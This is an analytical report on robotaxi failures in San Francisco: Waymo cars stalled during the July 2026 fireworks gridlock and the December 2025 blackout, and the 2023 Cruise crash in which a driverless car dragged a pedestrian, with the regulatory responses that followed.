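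It is unknown why the cars at the back stayed put. Their software may have classified pulling out as unsafe, or they may have requested remote assistance and received no response. Many people in the area lost phone service that night, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, told the station that cars could get stuck if they lost communications or if there were too few remote assistants. But he was speaking generally, and Waymo's published explanation was traffic.

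### Counting cars from clips

Waymo declined to tell KQED how many cars had trouble or how many its staff had to move. The published counts come mostly from people who were there. The lowest is from NBC News, which found at least a dozen stationary Waymos in videos, according to ALT 98.7's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026). SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) turned that minimum into an estimate of "around a dozen" affected cars. Jermaine Ellis, who filmed the jam, told ABC7 San Francisco that he saw about 20 get stuck.

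The best figure for the number of stuck cars is KQED's "more than 30". It comes from the caption of an attendee's photograph and covers only the parking area for the show, so the citywide total was probably higher. ABC7 San Francisco's "dozens" is consistent with it. Adding the counts together could count some cars twice, because Ellis may have seen some of the same ones. Thirty cars would be about one in forty of the 1,200 or more that Bloomberg later estimated Waymo had in the San Francisco area. Most of the fleet was not stuck, unless the true number was many times larger.

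The clips give a different impression because people film the streets where cars have stopped. Rose Peterson, a passenger that night, described a row of Waymos without "a single normal car", though human drivers filled the roads around the Presidio that evening. In its reply to Lurie's letter, Waymo said its cars had successfully served the NBA All-Star Weekend and World Cup matches. That may be true, but video of a car driving away normally after a match is unlikely to spread widely, so a failure rate can't be calculated from video alone.

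Until a tow truck came, video also couldn't show which cars had run out of charge. Waymo has that information for every car, and Lurie asked the state to make robotaxi companies share live operating data with cities.

Residents' videos can easily be misreported, as Peterson's was. She filmed her Waymo driving over a lit firework, and an empty Waymo elsewhere in the city caught fire after doing the same. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, wrote that both cars had caught fire, but ABC7 San Francisco reported that Peterson's did not, and Waymo said it was undamaged. The two cars may share a weakness in recognizing fireworks on the road, but two cases in one night are too few to tell.

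## Waymo cars stopped by the 2025 San Francisco blackout, from city and regulatory records

Outsiders know far more about the blackout of December 20, 2025 than about the July 4 jam because both Waymo and San Francisco gave figures on it to the California Public Utilities Commission. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions in a filing on January 30. The city's transport agency responded two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), writing also for the police, fire and emergency management departments. Waymo's figures come from its fleet's logs, while the city had only reports from callers, crews and transit operators.

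### From the first dark signals to the last complaints

The outage cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and at one point affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*. The two filings together give this sequence:

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Some traffic signals are already out | Waymo |
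| 2:18 p.m. | Firefighters set out for the burning substation; the first unit arrives at 2:20 and finds a Waymo blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 3:00 p.m. | 911 dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline for first responders | SFMTA |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation begin to far exceed the usual volume | Waymo |
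| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out toward Natoma and 7th streets; a disabled Waymo stops it on the way | SFMTA |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo later blocks one of their units | SFMTA |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | Reports to the city peak | SFMTA |

The city blames the outage on a substation fire, but traffic signals were failing at noon, more than two hours before crews left for the substation. Neither Waymo nor the city explained the gap. A smaller failure may have come first, or the trouble at the substation may have begun before anyone saw flames.

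Waymo wrote that its cars had no notable problems with dark signals in these early hours. At about 2:20 p.m., firefighters at the substation had to move a Waymo to make room for other units. That could be consistent with Waymo's account, since a fire scene can cause problems for a car for reasons unrelated to signals. Still, dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 p.m., so the city was having trouble with some cars well before requests surged at 5 p.m.

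Reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended service. The suspension prevented new trips, but hundreds of cars still had to park or drive back to a depot, partly through the same dark intersections, and those already waiting for an answer stayed where they were. People may also have reported some cars late, for example when they passed one that had been stuck since 5:30.

Waymo and Mayor Daniel Lurie gave different accounts of why the company stopped service. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following week, that it paused service as the outage dragged on and officials urged residents to stay off the streets. Lurie said he called Waymo's chief executive after hearing about blocked emergency vehicles and asked for the cars to leave the road at once. "They complied," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*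 (2025). Neither gave the time of the call, so it is unclear whether the 5:55 decision followed it. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon, except in areas that still had no power.

### Why the cars waited for an answer

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to remote assistance to confirm that they may cross. The car then waits until an agent has handled the request, Waymo said in its filing. Agents usually do this promptly, but on the evening of December 20 a backlog of requests left some cars stopped at intersections.

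According to McNamara, the ADS resolves most requests before an agent answers, so the blackout requests seem to have belonged to the minority in which the car doesn't proceed without an answer. If the cars had been allowed to cross after, for example, thirty seconds without one, they would have blocked far fewer lanes despite the staff shortage, but they would have crossed some intersections without the check Waymo wanted.

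Waymo introduced the check during its early deployment out of "an abundance of caution". Its lawyer told the CPUC that the check had worked in earlier, smaller outages. That is plausible, because a few dark signals in one neighborhood produce few enough requests for the agents to handle. The procedure depended on outages staying small relative to the number of agents. As the fleet grew, each large outage would involve more cars, and the procedure itself did not limit how many could send requests at once.

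Waymo did not say why requests did not surge until 5 p.m. The outage may have spread, or Saturday evening traffic may have built up. The cars also had to interpret hand signals from police officers directing traffic at some intersections. Waymo did not publish the number of requests or the number of agents on duty, so outsiders cannot tell how far demand exceeded capacity.

Waiting cars could hold up others. Waymo listed "yielding behind another stationary vehicle" among the possible reasons for the stops its fleet logged that day. The stationary vehicle could have been another Waymo, in which case one unanswered request would have stopped both cars.

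Poor phone coverage is another possible cause, since a car can't request help without a network. *Frozen Waymos backed up San Francisco traffic during a widespread power outage* (Lawler, The Verge) mentioned limited wireless data along with the dark signals. But Waymo did not name coverage when the CPUC asked what had caused the stops, and its account of the many requests agents received suggests that many cars had a working connection. A slow network could still have delayed the live video that agents check before answering, much as limited bandwidth slowed Cruise's advisors in North Beach in 2023. The city listed communications outages among the disasters companies should plan for, but it did not report one for December 20.

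### 829 cars and 1,593 stops

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the outage area and had 1,593 stoppage events there. The CPUC defines a stoppage event as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help, such as an answer from remote assistance. Waymo wrote that the car eventually drove on by itself in over 96 percent of these events.

Several accounts have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. That is impossible if only 829 were in the area. The cars averaged just under two stops each, but some may have stopped five or six times and others not at all, so probably fewer than 829 stalled. iTiger's *Waymo's San Francisco outage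 raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* puts Waymo's whole fleet, in five metropolitan areas, at little more than 2,500 cars at the time, so the mistaken figure would mean that more than half of the fleet had stalled in one city.

The correct figure is also hard to interpret. It includes stops at congested merges and stops caused by other people's erratic driving. Waymo also argued that nobody can be sure a car needed the help it received unless an expert reviews the case. For these reasons, the count overstates how often the confirmation check held up a car. But it also treats a two-minute pause the same as a forty-minute blockage. If every stop had lasted only the minimum, the cars would still have stood still for a total of 53 hours. The real total must be higher, but Waymo has not published the durations needed to calculate it.

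Waymo contrasted these stops with the more than 7,000 dark signals that its cars "successfully traversed" that Saturday, about eight for each car in the outage area. There was roughly one stop for every five of these crossings, but that ratio doesn't show how often cars got stuck at dark signals, because many of the stops happened elsewhere. A car that waited three minutes for an agent and then crossed could also count as both a stop and a success, so KQED's paraphrase, that the cars crossed 7,000 intersections "without incident", claims more than Waymo did. Waymo would have to publish the number of stops at dark signals before anyone could calculate a failure rate.

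The remaining stops, just under 4 percent, ended with the car being retrieved. The city calculated from this percentage that there could have been as many as 64 retrievals. Waymo spokesperson Ethan Teicher later told KQED that roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two more. Waymo's count includes some cars that had parked outside the flow of traffic.

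SFMTA found at least four incidents in which first responders had documented moving a robotaxi, while Waymo counted two. The city counts its traffic control staff among the emergency responders it dispatches, so differing definitions might explain some of the gap.

### What callers and crews reported

The city identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It received reports of 32 through 311, its non-emergency line, and seven through 911. Fire department leaders reported three and transit operators three. These add up to 45, so the city must have received reports of some incidents from more than one source. About a quarter of the incidents involved several robotaxis. In seven incidents, a stuck Waymo blocked a city transit vehicle, once for 41 minutes.

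The most serious case was the ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. City staff first called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 to have the car moved, and called again at 5:55 to ask when its field team would arrive. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city's filing doesn't give the patient's condition or outcome. In January, before the city published these times, Waymo's lawyer had told the CPUC that there were a "small number" of stops in front of first responders' vehicles and that they were "of short duration". That description is hard to defend for this case, given the city's account.

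During the Grant Avenue fire, the city messaged robotaxi companies at 5:32 p.m. and again at 5:37, telling them to avoid the area. A Waymo blocked the whole street in front of a fire unit. A dispatcher called at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later. The city didn't say whether the car entered after the first message or was already there. The timing matters because a message can keep a moving car out but may not help one that is waiting for an agent.

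Dispatchers made 31 calls between roughly 3 and 8 p.m. to the hotline the city used to get stuck cars moved. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, an average of five minutes each, but one lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives at a city hearing in March attributed the slow answers to the same surge in remote assistance requests that had delayed the cars.

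The hotline had also failed in June 2025, when the city had activated its emergency operations center. SFMTA wrote that dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text. Waymo called the December blackout a "novel" challenge, which may be true of its scale but not of the hotline problem.

The city considers its figures too low. During an emergency, its staff put responding ahead of keeping records, and transit controllers mentioned more blocked vehicles aloud than anyone wrote down. The city counted multiple calls about the same car as one of the 42 incidents. It excluded complaints that gave no specific location and many stalls known only from the press or social media, including some on the following days.

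The effects of the cars are harder to separate from those of the outage. The city's 911 operators received 3,978 calls that day, about 40 percent more than usual, and the large majority were unrelated to robotaxis. The fire department's calls rose by 58 percent over 24 hours as people got stuck in elevators and building alarms went off. With traffic signals out, some buses and ambulances would have been late even with no Waymos on the road.

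The rise from six incidents to 42 has a similar problem, because the baseline is a single ordinary Saturday and people may be more likely to report a stopped robotaxi when traffic is already bad. The increase is good evidence that the cars caused more trouble than usual, but it doesn't show how much of the congestion they caused. The ambulance and fire cases are stronger evidence because the crews identified the obstacle. The city was more concerned with what might happen with a larger fleet, or in an earthquake, than with assigning precise blame for December.

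### Trade secrets, an apology and the fixes

Waymo at first refused to disclose how many times its cars had stopped. At a CPUC conference on January 9, its lawyer, Jack Stoddard, called the number a trade secret, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026). He argued that a competitor could combine it with a map of the dark traffic signals and the hours of the outage to learn how intensively Waymo uses its fleet. When the judge, Robert Mason, asked whether a bare number, such as 75 cars, would be confidential, Stoddard said yes. Some of the audience responded with "skeptical chuckles", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*.

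The argument for confidentiality is weak for a citywide total, which doesn't reveal where or when any car stopped. A list of locations and times might let a rival work out where Waymo keeps its cars on a Saturday evening, so the argument is stronger there. Three weeks later Waymo released the total voluntarily, while maintaining that the stoppage data in its regular reports is confidential. San Francisco also wants the locations and durations, which planners could use to see, for example, whether cars tend to get stuck near fire stations. The city argues that this public interest outweighs the companies' claims.

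On March 2, a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors questioned Waymo. The company's representatives apologized, and Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response program, said that Waymo "takes full responsibility for the communication gaps that occurred that evening". His statement applies more clearly to the hotline than to the cars stopped in the intersections.

According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, what the ratio of remote operators to cars was, or when the company would have enough capacity to respond faster. KQED reported that Cooper also told the supervisors he could not say at that time how many extra staff Waymo had hired for surges. Neither account gives any other reason for withholding information, although Waymo had cited trade secrets in January.

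The refusal to give a ratio of remote operators to cars is odd, because KQED reported from the same hearing that Waymo had 70 operators for about 3,000 cars. KQED wrote that the company "employs" 70, but McNamara wrote in a February letter that about 70 were on duty at any moment, so the total staff must be larger. Neither figure shows how many were working during the blackout, which the supervisors would need to know to judge the response.

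Waymo's main technical fixes reduce the number of requests for confirmation from its cars. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives cars there more context and lets them cross dark signals with fewer confirmations. An internal alert also goes off when requests about dark signals surge. On December 20, Waymo suspended service almost an hour after the surge, so an earlier warning could have helped. Waymo said it had also given its hotline dispatchers more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

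Dropping confirmations removes a delay and very little safety if agents approved nearly every request, but if they regularly stopped cars from making mistakes, the new software has to avoid those mistakes without them. Waymo gave no figure in its filing for how often an agent had told a car not to cross. The fixes are also specific to blackouts and would have done little on July 4, 2026, when crowds and closed roads trapped the cars.

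Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance told the CPUC that no company could keep enough remote operators for emergencies, because emergencies come without warning. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the supervisors that the company analyzes demand in detail and can add agents to match. He also said that the location of its agents, some of whom are in the Philippines, played no part in the December problems. Gruberg is more convincing about sudden events, since even a good forecast of ordinary demand won't predict a substation fire. But his objection is weaker if the cars send fewer requests to remote agents, and Waymo seems to be relying mainly on reducing those requests.

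### The CPUC's unfinished rulemaking

The CPUC collected all this in proceeding R.25-08-013, which it had opened in August 2025, before the blackout, to update its rules for robotaxi passenger service. San Francisco asked the commission to take up disaster planning early. Under the city's proposal, the CPUC and the DMV would require each company to write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, consult local agencies on it and test it with them in exercises. The company would have to update the plan as it added cars or territory. The city reasoned that "systemic risk increases as vehicle volume increases".

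Waymo opposed such rules. It wrote in January that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the proceeding to address. In a February 13 reply, it asked the CPUC not to regulate how companies prepare for incidents, grouping this with other proposals it considered unnecessary, costly or too rigid. The reply is reproduced in SEIU's *Appendix to Complaint* (2026), a set of exhibits from the union's case against Waymo. The city had asked for a say in the company's plan for incidents and a chance to test it. Waymo's fixes inside the car provide neither, although a company that knows its own system may well write a better plan than a regulator could.

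Commissioner Matthew Baker of the California Public Utilities Commission set the scope of the proceeding on April 14, 2026, and issued his first proposed decision on September 4. The proposal, *Track 1A Decision* (2026), covers exemptions from general carrier rules, the return of suspended permits, disclosure of operating limits, airports, and cars built without driver's controls. It does not cover disaster planning. The commissioners could vote on it on October 8 at the earliest, and it has no legal effect unless they approve it. Even if they do, the proceeding would stay open, and the next decision would address children riding alone.

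In August 2026, the CPUC allowed Waymo to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). San Francisco had told the commission in February that companies cooperate best with local agencies while a permit decision is pending. By that reasoning, the approval removed some of the pressure on Waymo to agree on an emergency plan.

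### Emergency zones, response times and penalties

Other parts of the state government acted sooner. A 2024 law, AB 1777, already required faster responses to first responders starting in July 2026. On April 28, 2026, the California DMV adopted detailed regulations, which it describes in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists July 1 as the start date for their emergency provisions. Governor Gavin Newsom later signed another law, SB 1246, which Engadget covered in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*.

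| Requirement | Origin | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds | AB 1777 and DMV regulations | July 1, 2026 |
| Direct cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's electronic order | DMV regulations | July 1, 2026 |
| Pay local penalties if a car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes in an emergency | SB 1246 | July 1, 2028 |
| Provide local technicians who can help at the scene | SB 1246 | July 1, 2028 |
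| Tell local authorities where cars are, and their status, during a system-wide failure | SB 1246 | July 1, 2028 |

The hotline wait of some 50 minutes on December 20 would have far exceeded the 30-second limit. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood called the gap "massive" at the March hearing, KQED reported. An analysis for the California Legislature notes that from July 2026 each car must also carry a two-way voice device, so that a firefighter standing beside it can talk to a remote operator. This gives firefighters a second way to reach the company but doesn't add any operators.

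Sources differ on what the two-minute rule requires. In the DMV's summary, companies have two minutes after an order to direct their fleets to leave, while KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* describes the rule as a deadline for clearing the cars. A company could meet the first version by sending a command that a stuck car cannot carry out. That would not have been enough for the firefighters near Grant Avenue, who needed the street open. San Francisco's emergency and fire departments had asked Waymo in March to connect their warnings directly to its software, but Cooper would not commit to that at the hearing.

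SB 1246's penalties concern first responders, so they would probably have applied to the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late, but not to the transit vehicle delayed for 41 minutes. It is unclear whether the duty to report cars' locations would have applied. Waymo says no component of its system failed that day, so it could argue that a backlog of requests is not a "system-wide failure", even if the effect on the street is much the same.

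Under the DMV's regulations, police can also send a company a notice of noncompliance when one of its cars commits a moving violation. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, autonomous vehicle safety specialist Phil Koopman doubted that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean much to a big company. He saw some validity in the argument that "just keeping score" could be enough to motivate one, and said the important thing was what happened as a result. A hundred notices for the same mistake in different cars would also point to a defect shared across the fleet, which a single ticket could not do.

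The DMV can impose a stronger sanction than a notice by restricting where a company drives, in what weather, at what speed and with how many cars. A cap on the number of cars would limit how many could stop together in a blackout. In November 2026, the DMV used its power to restrict operations to ban Waymo's driverless freeway driving, which it called "an imminent hazard to public safety", as quoted in Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). The ban did not affect city streets, where the cars had stopped during the blackout.

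## The 2023 Cruise pedestrian-dragging crash, from the technical investigation

The DMV can go further than a freeway ban and suspend a company's permits. It suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023, three weeks after one of the company's driverless cars hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Cruise commissioned two studies of what happened. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent used the car's logs to look for the technical cause. Cruise filed both studies with the CPUC in January 2024, with much of Exponent's blacked out (Cruise, 2024).

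### The Nissan and the crosswalk

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light to cross Market Street onto 5th Street. The light turned green and both set off. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

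The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking and carried her on its hood and roof for about 1.7 seconds. She then fell into the Cruise car's lane. The Nissan's driver fled. Police considered the driver most at fault but also cited the woman for a violation.

The Cruise car had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the paths the car predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But the ADS only checked whether either path would cross the car's own. Exponent found that it did not account for the possibility that the woman and the Nissan might hit each other, so nothing prompted it to slow down.

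The car had also sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) argues that this may have broken California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action as necessary for the pedestrian's safety. She did clear the lane as predicted, but the extra speed left the car less time to react when she came back into it.

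### Half a second without braking

Exponent timed each event from the moment the Cruise car touched the woman:

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman; the Cruise car is traveling at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane; the car is 21.5 feet from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The ADS sends braking and steering commands at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
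| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again |
| 5.8 | The ADS detects a problem with the wheels and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Exponent calculated that the car would have narrowly avoided her if it had sent the braking command as she landed. It sent the command about half a second later, after covering roughly 15 of the 21.5 feet. By then it could no longer track her reliably, and it braked because an unidentified object was in its way. Cruise had programmed its cars to assume that such an object might be a person, which Koopman counts among the things that went right.

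Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. It assumed that drivers typically need at least 1.1 seconds to react, even to a hazard they expect, so someone who noticed her only as she landed would not have braked before the impact. Someone who reacted to the Nissan's collision would have had 2.9 seconds. Exponent allowed at least two seconds to react at night and 1.1 seconds to stop, so a quick driver would have needed only about 0.2 seconds more. That driver would have braked for almost a second before the impact and might have hit her at close to walking pace.

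Exponent's conclusion about the car is harder to accept. Its summary says the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. But by Exponent's own calculation, braking as late as 2.1 seconds after that collision would have prevented contact. A car that took half a second to respond should have stopped in time. The blacked-out pages may explain the discrepancy. As Koopman notes, robotaxi companies promote their cars' superhuman reaction times, which makes an average human driver a rather lenient standard for judging them.

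### A frontal impact recorded as a side impact

After the front bumper touched the woman, the collision detection software used the positions of nearby objects, as sensed just before the impact, to determine which part of the car had hit something. She was lying so low and close that the lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, picked up only one raised leg, bent toward the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

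The software used the location of the impact to estimate how severe the collision was and choose a response. In this case, a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, after which the car stays where it is. A side impact counted as less severe and led to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over at the edge of the road. According to Exponent, the car's failure to recognize the pedestrian as a person did not affect this choice, because the software treated anything that was not a motor vehicle as a possible pedestrian.

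The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, and might still have stayed there if its map had labeled the edge of that lane correctly. Because of the wrong label, the ADS did not accept the spot, and after a twentieth of a second the car drove on to find another.

The car moved about 20 feet with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. It never recognized that she was there. Its left side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify or track them. Her body resisted the car's motion, and the left rear wheel turned out of step with the others, which the ADS interpreted as a malfunction. Exponent calls the ADS's response an immediate stop, but the car took another three seconds to come to rest, with a rear wheel on her legs. If the wheels had turned normally, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet.

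### When pulling over makes things worse

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with NHTSA, states that the company's cars were designed to limit both danger and disruption after a collision. In many cases they pulled over, and in others they stayed where they were, depending on who or what was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

After a scraped fender, pulling over is better than stopping in a live lane, where the car may cause a second collision or hold up an ambulance. San Francisco had complained for more than a year about Cruise cars blocking traffic. Koopman (2024) conjectures in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that Cruise may have programmed the pullover in response to such complaints. The public version of the investigation gives no reason beyond the aim of reaching a minimal risk condition.

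Staying put after a scrape mostly causes delay, while driving off with someone under the car can maim or kill them. Cruise's software chose whether to stay or drive on using an estimate of where the impact had occurred, and that estimate was least reliable when the person was low and close to the car. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have continued without investigating.

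Koopman proposes that the car should wait for remote staff to confirm that it can move after any collision that may have involved a pedestrian. The Cruise car sent a request to remote assistance but did not wait for an answer. Staff in Arizona connected within about five seconds of the impact, and one of them later recalled that the car "was already pulling over". They would have had to intervene within two seconds to prevent the dragging.

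Waiting for remote staff has risks. In the 2025 blackout, a backlog of requests left Waymo cars blocking intersections. But collisions with pedestrians are so rare that a rule requiring cars to wait only after those collisions would add almost nothing to the queue. A car that hit someone during a blackout could still wait a long time for an answer, but it should stay put anyway.

The remote agents also need to know how to respond to what they see. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called emergency services, although the agents had clearly seen a collision with a pedestrian. A bystander called 911 about two minutes after the crash.

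### One crash, 950 defective systems

Cruise filed the recall on November 2, 2023. The recall covered 950 units of Cruise's driverless software, and the company estimated that all of them had the defect. Cruise identified the units from software release records going back to October 2021. In a document on its own investigation, NHTSA describes them as 950 vehicles. The number does not show how many were carrying passengers on the night of the crash.

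The company had spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to find out whether the fault could recur. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could happen again once every 10 million to 100 million miles. In the filing, the company didn't explain the tenfold range or say whether the estimate assumed a map error like the one on 5th Street.

Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles in total when the crash happened. If the true rate were one such crash per 10 million miles, the chance of at least one in that distance would be about 39 percent. At one per 100 million miles, it would be about 5 percent. The crash is more consistent with the higher rate, although a single event can't rule out the lower one.

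Even a very rare fault matters when every car has it. At Cruise's estimated rates, a car driving 50,000 miles a year would have such a collision once every 200 to 2,000 years. A fleet of 950 cars, each driving that far, would have one every two and a half months to two years.

Cruise's stated remedy was an update to its collision detection software. Cruise said that with the update, the car would have stayed where it was on October 2. It had already installed the update on test cars with human supervisors on board, and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before service resumed. The update covers what a car does after an impact, so a car with it could still have hit the woman at 18.6 mph. It does not address the car's failure to anticipate the Nissan's collision, keep track of a woman a few feet away, or respond to her legs in the camera image.

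The crash revealed a shared defect that could have appeared in any city where Cruise drove. The map error was also shared, but it would have affected only cars that stopped at that spot. Only one car dragged a person, so this was not a simultaneous failure like the server loss of June 2022. It was not a series of failures either, since there is no second case on record.

### From one crash to a grounded fleet

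On the afternoon of October 3, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether the company should ground the fleet until it had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and chief operating officer Gil West decided that the evidence did not justify grounding the cars, given their overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

The cars kept running for three more weeks. At the pace Cruise had reported for the first half of 2023, its San Francisco fleet alone would have driven about 220,000 driverless miles in that time. At the pessimistic recurrence rate, the chance of another such collision was around 2 percent. Vogt and West could not have known on October 3 that the risk was this small, because the company did not finish its estimate until October 26.

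The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 and gave two reasons. The first was that the car's behavior raised doubts about whether Cruise's other cars could respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians. The agency treated one car's behavior as evidence about the whole fleet, which is reasonable when every car runs the same software. The second was that Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover when it met the agency on October 3, which made it harder for the DMV to judge the cars' safety.

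The second reason led to a long dispute about a 45-second Cruise recording that showed the dragging. Nearly all the Cruise employees who attended the meeting told Quinn Emanuel that Cruise had played it, though over a poor internet connection. The DMV said that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and one Cruise employee agreed. A forensic search of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought that Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video, but that the regulators might not have been able to see the end of it.

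The law firm considered this question secondary, because nobody at Cruise told the DMV about the dragging, though more than 100 employees knew about it by that morning. The company planned to let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions. Notes from a preparatory meeting that day show that a company lawyer considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue". Some employees later recalled that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not noticed it. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, who saw the video that afternoon on a working connection, noticed the movement and asked about it.

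Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The company was still telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, hours after its leaders knew otherwise. Forbes reported the dragging on October 6, citing the San Francisco supervisor Aaron Peskin. The DMV received a copy of the full video a week later.

Koopman thinks the DMV arguably suspended Cruise's permits more because it felt deceived than because of the crash. The timing supports him, since the agency acted eleven days after it received the video and after a tense meeting about what Cruise had shown. But the order also cites the car's behavior, so Cruise might have lost the permits even if it had been more candid.

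The suspension applied only to California, and Cruise could still test cars there with a human driver. Two days later, the company stopped operating its driverless cars in every city, citing its new risk estimate, the DMV's decision and a desire to improve public trust. The crash led the DMV and Cruise to take the whole fleet off the road, but there was time to bring the cars in, so none had to stop in traffic.

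After the crash, Vogt resigned as Cruise's chief executive, the company dismissed nine other executives, and in December 2023 it laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The CPUC ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face a penalty for giving incomplete information, and in January 2024 the company offered to pay $75,000 and report more data on collisions and stops. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating at the time. Koopman cites a reported settlement of $8 million to $12 million with the injured woman. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

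### What the logs settled and who paid for the study

People at the scene could see part of what had happened. One contractor photographed a trail of blood leading to the car and had some idea that it had dragged the woman. But people there could not see that the software had recorded a side impact, or that a map error had made the car reject the place where it first stopped. The first news reports did not mention the Nissan. Cruise's short video corrected that omission, but it ended before the Cruise car moved again, so it left out the dragging.

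According to notes from October 3, a Cruise engineer planned to tell NHTSA that the car had pulled over because remote assistance had rated the collision as minor. The logged times rule this out, because the car moved before any agent could have rated the collision. Without those times, regulators might have blamed the agents for a choice the software made.

Cruise gave Quinn Emanuel unrestricted access to its staff and records. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. But the firm worked for Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators who disputed Cruise's account. Two remote agents had described the collision or the pullover in an earlier internal review, but they had lost their jobs by the time the firm learned of them. One declined an interview and the other did not reply.

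The report is most credible where it criticizes the companies that paid for it, such as when it blames poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. There is reason to be more cautious about its finding that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. The firm argued that Cruise was unlikely to have given NHTSA the full video on October 3 if it was trying to hide the video from the DMV. That is a fair point, but it does not explain why employees who knew about the dragging stayed silent in both meetings.

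Exponent inspected the car and went through its data frame by frame, but it relied on data and software tools from Cruise and said it could not guarantee that the material was accurate or complete. It also lacked time to evaluate every relevant part of the automated driving system. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2024) noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman's criticism is independent of Cruise, but he had to work from the same redacted study, so he offers another interpretation of the evidence without adding to it.

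Neither study covers the general safety of Cruise's cars. The public copy also omits much of the section on how the software ranked collisions and chose a response, so outsiders can't check whether other kinds of impact could have made a Cruise car pull over with someone underneath.

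## Recall reports on errors shared by every car

Cruise commissioned Exponent's study voluntarily, but a company must file a recall report with NHTSA when it decides its software has a safety defect. NHTSA publishes these reports. Cruise filed at least four between 2022 and 2024, and Waymo filed eight between 2024 and 2026.

### What a company must report

In a recall report, the company describes the defect, the risk it creates and the events that led to the recall. It states how many units may have the defect, estimates what percentage of them do, and describes how it has fixed them or plans to. It also has to explain how the recalled products differ from similar ones it did not recall.

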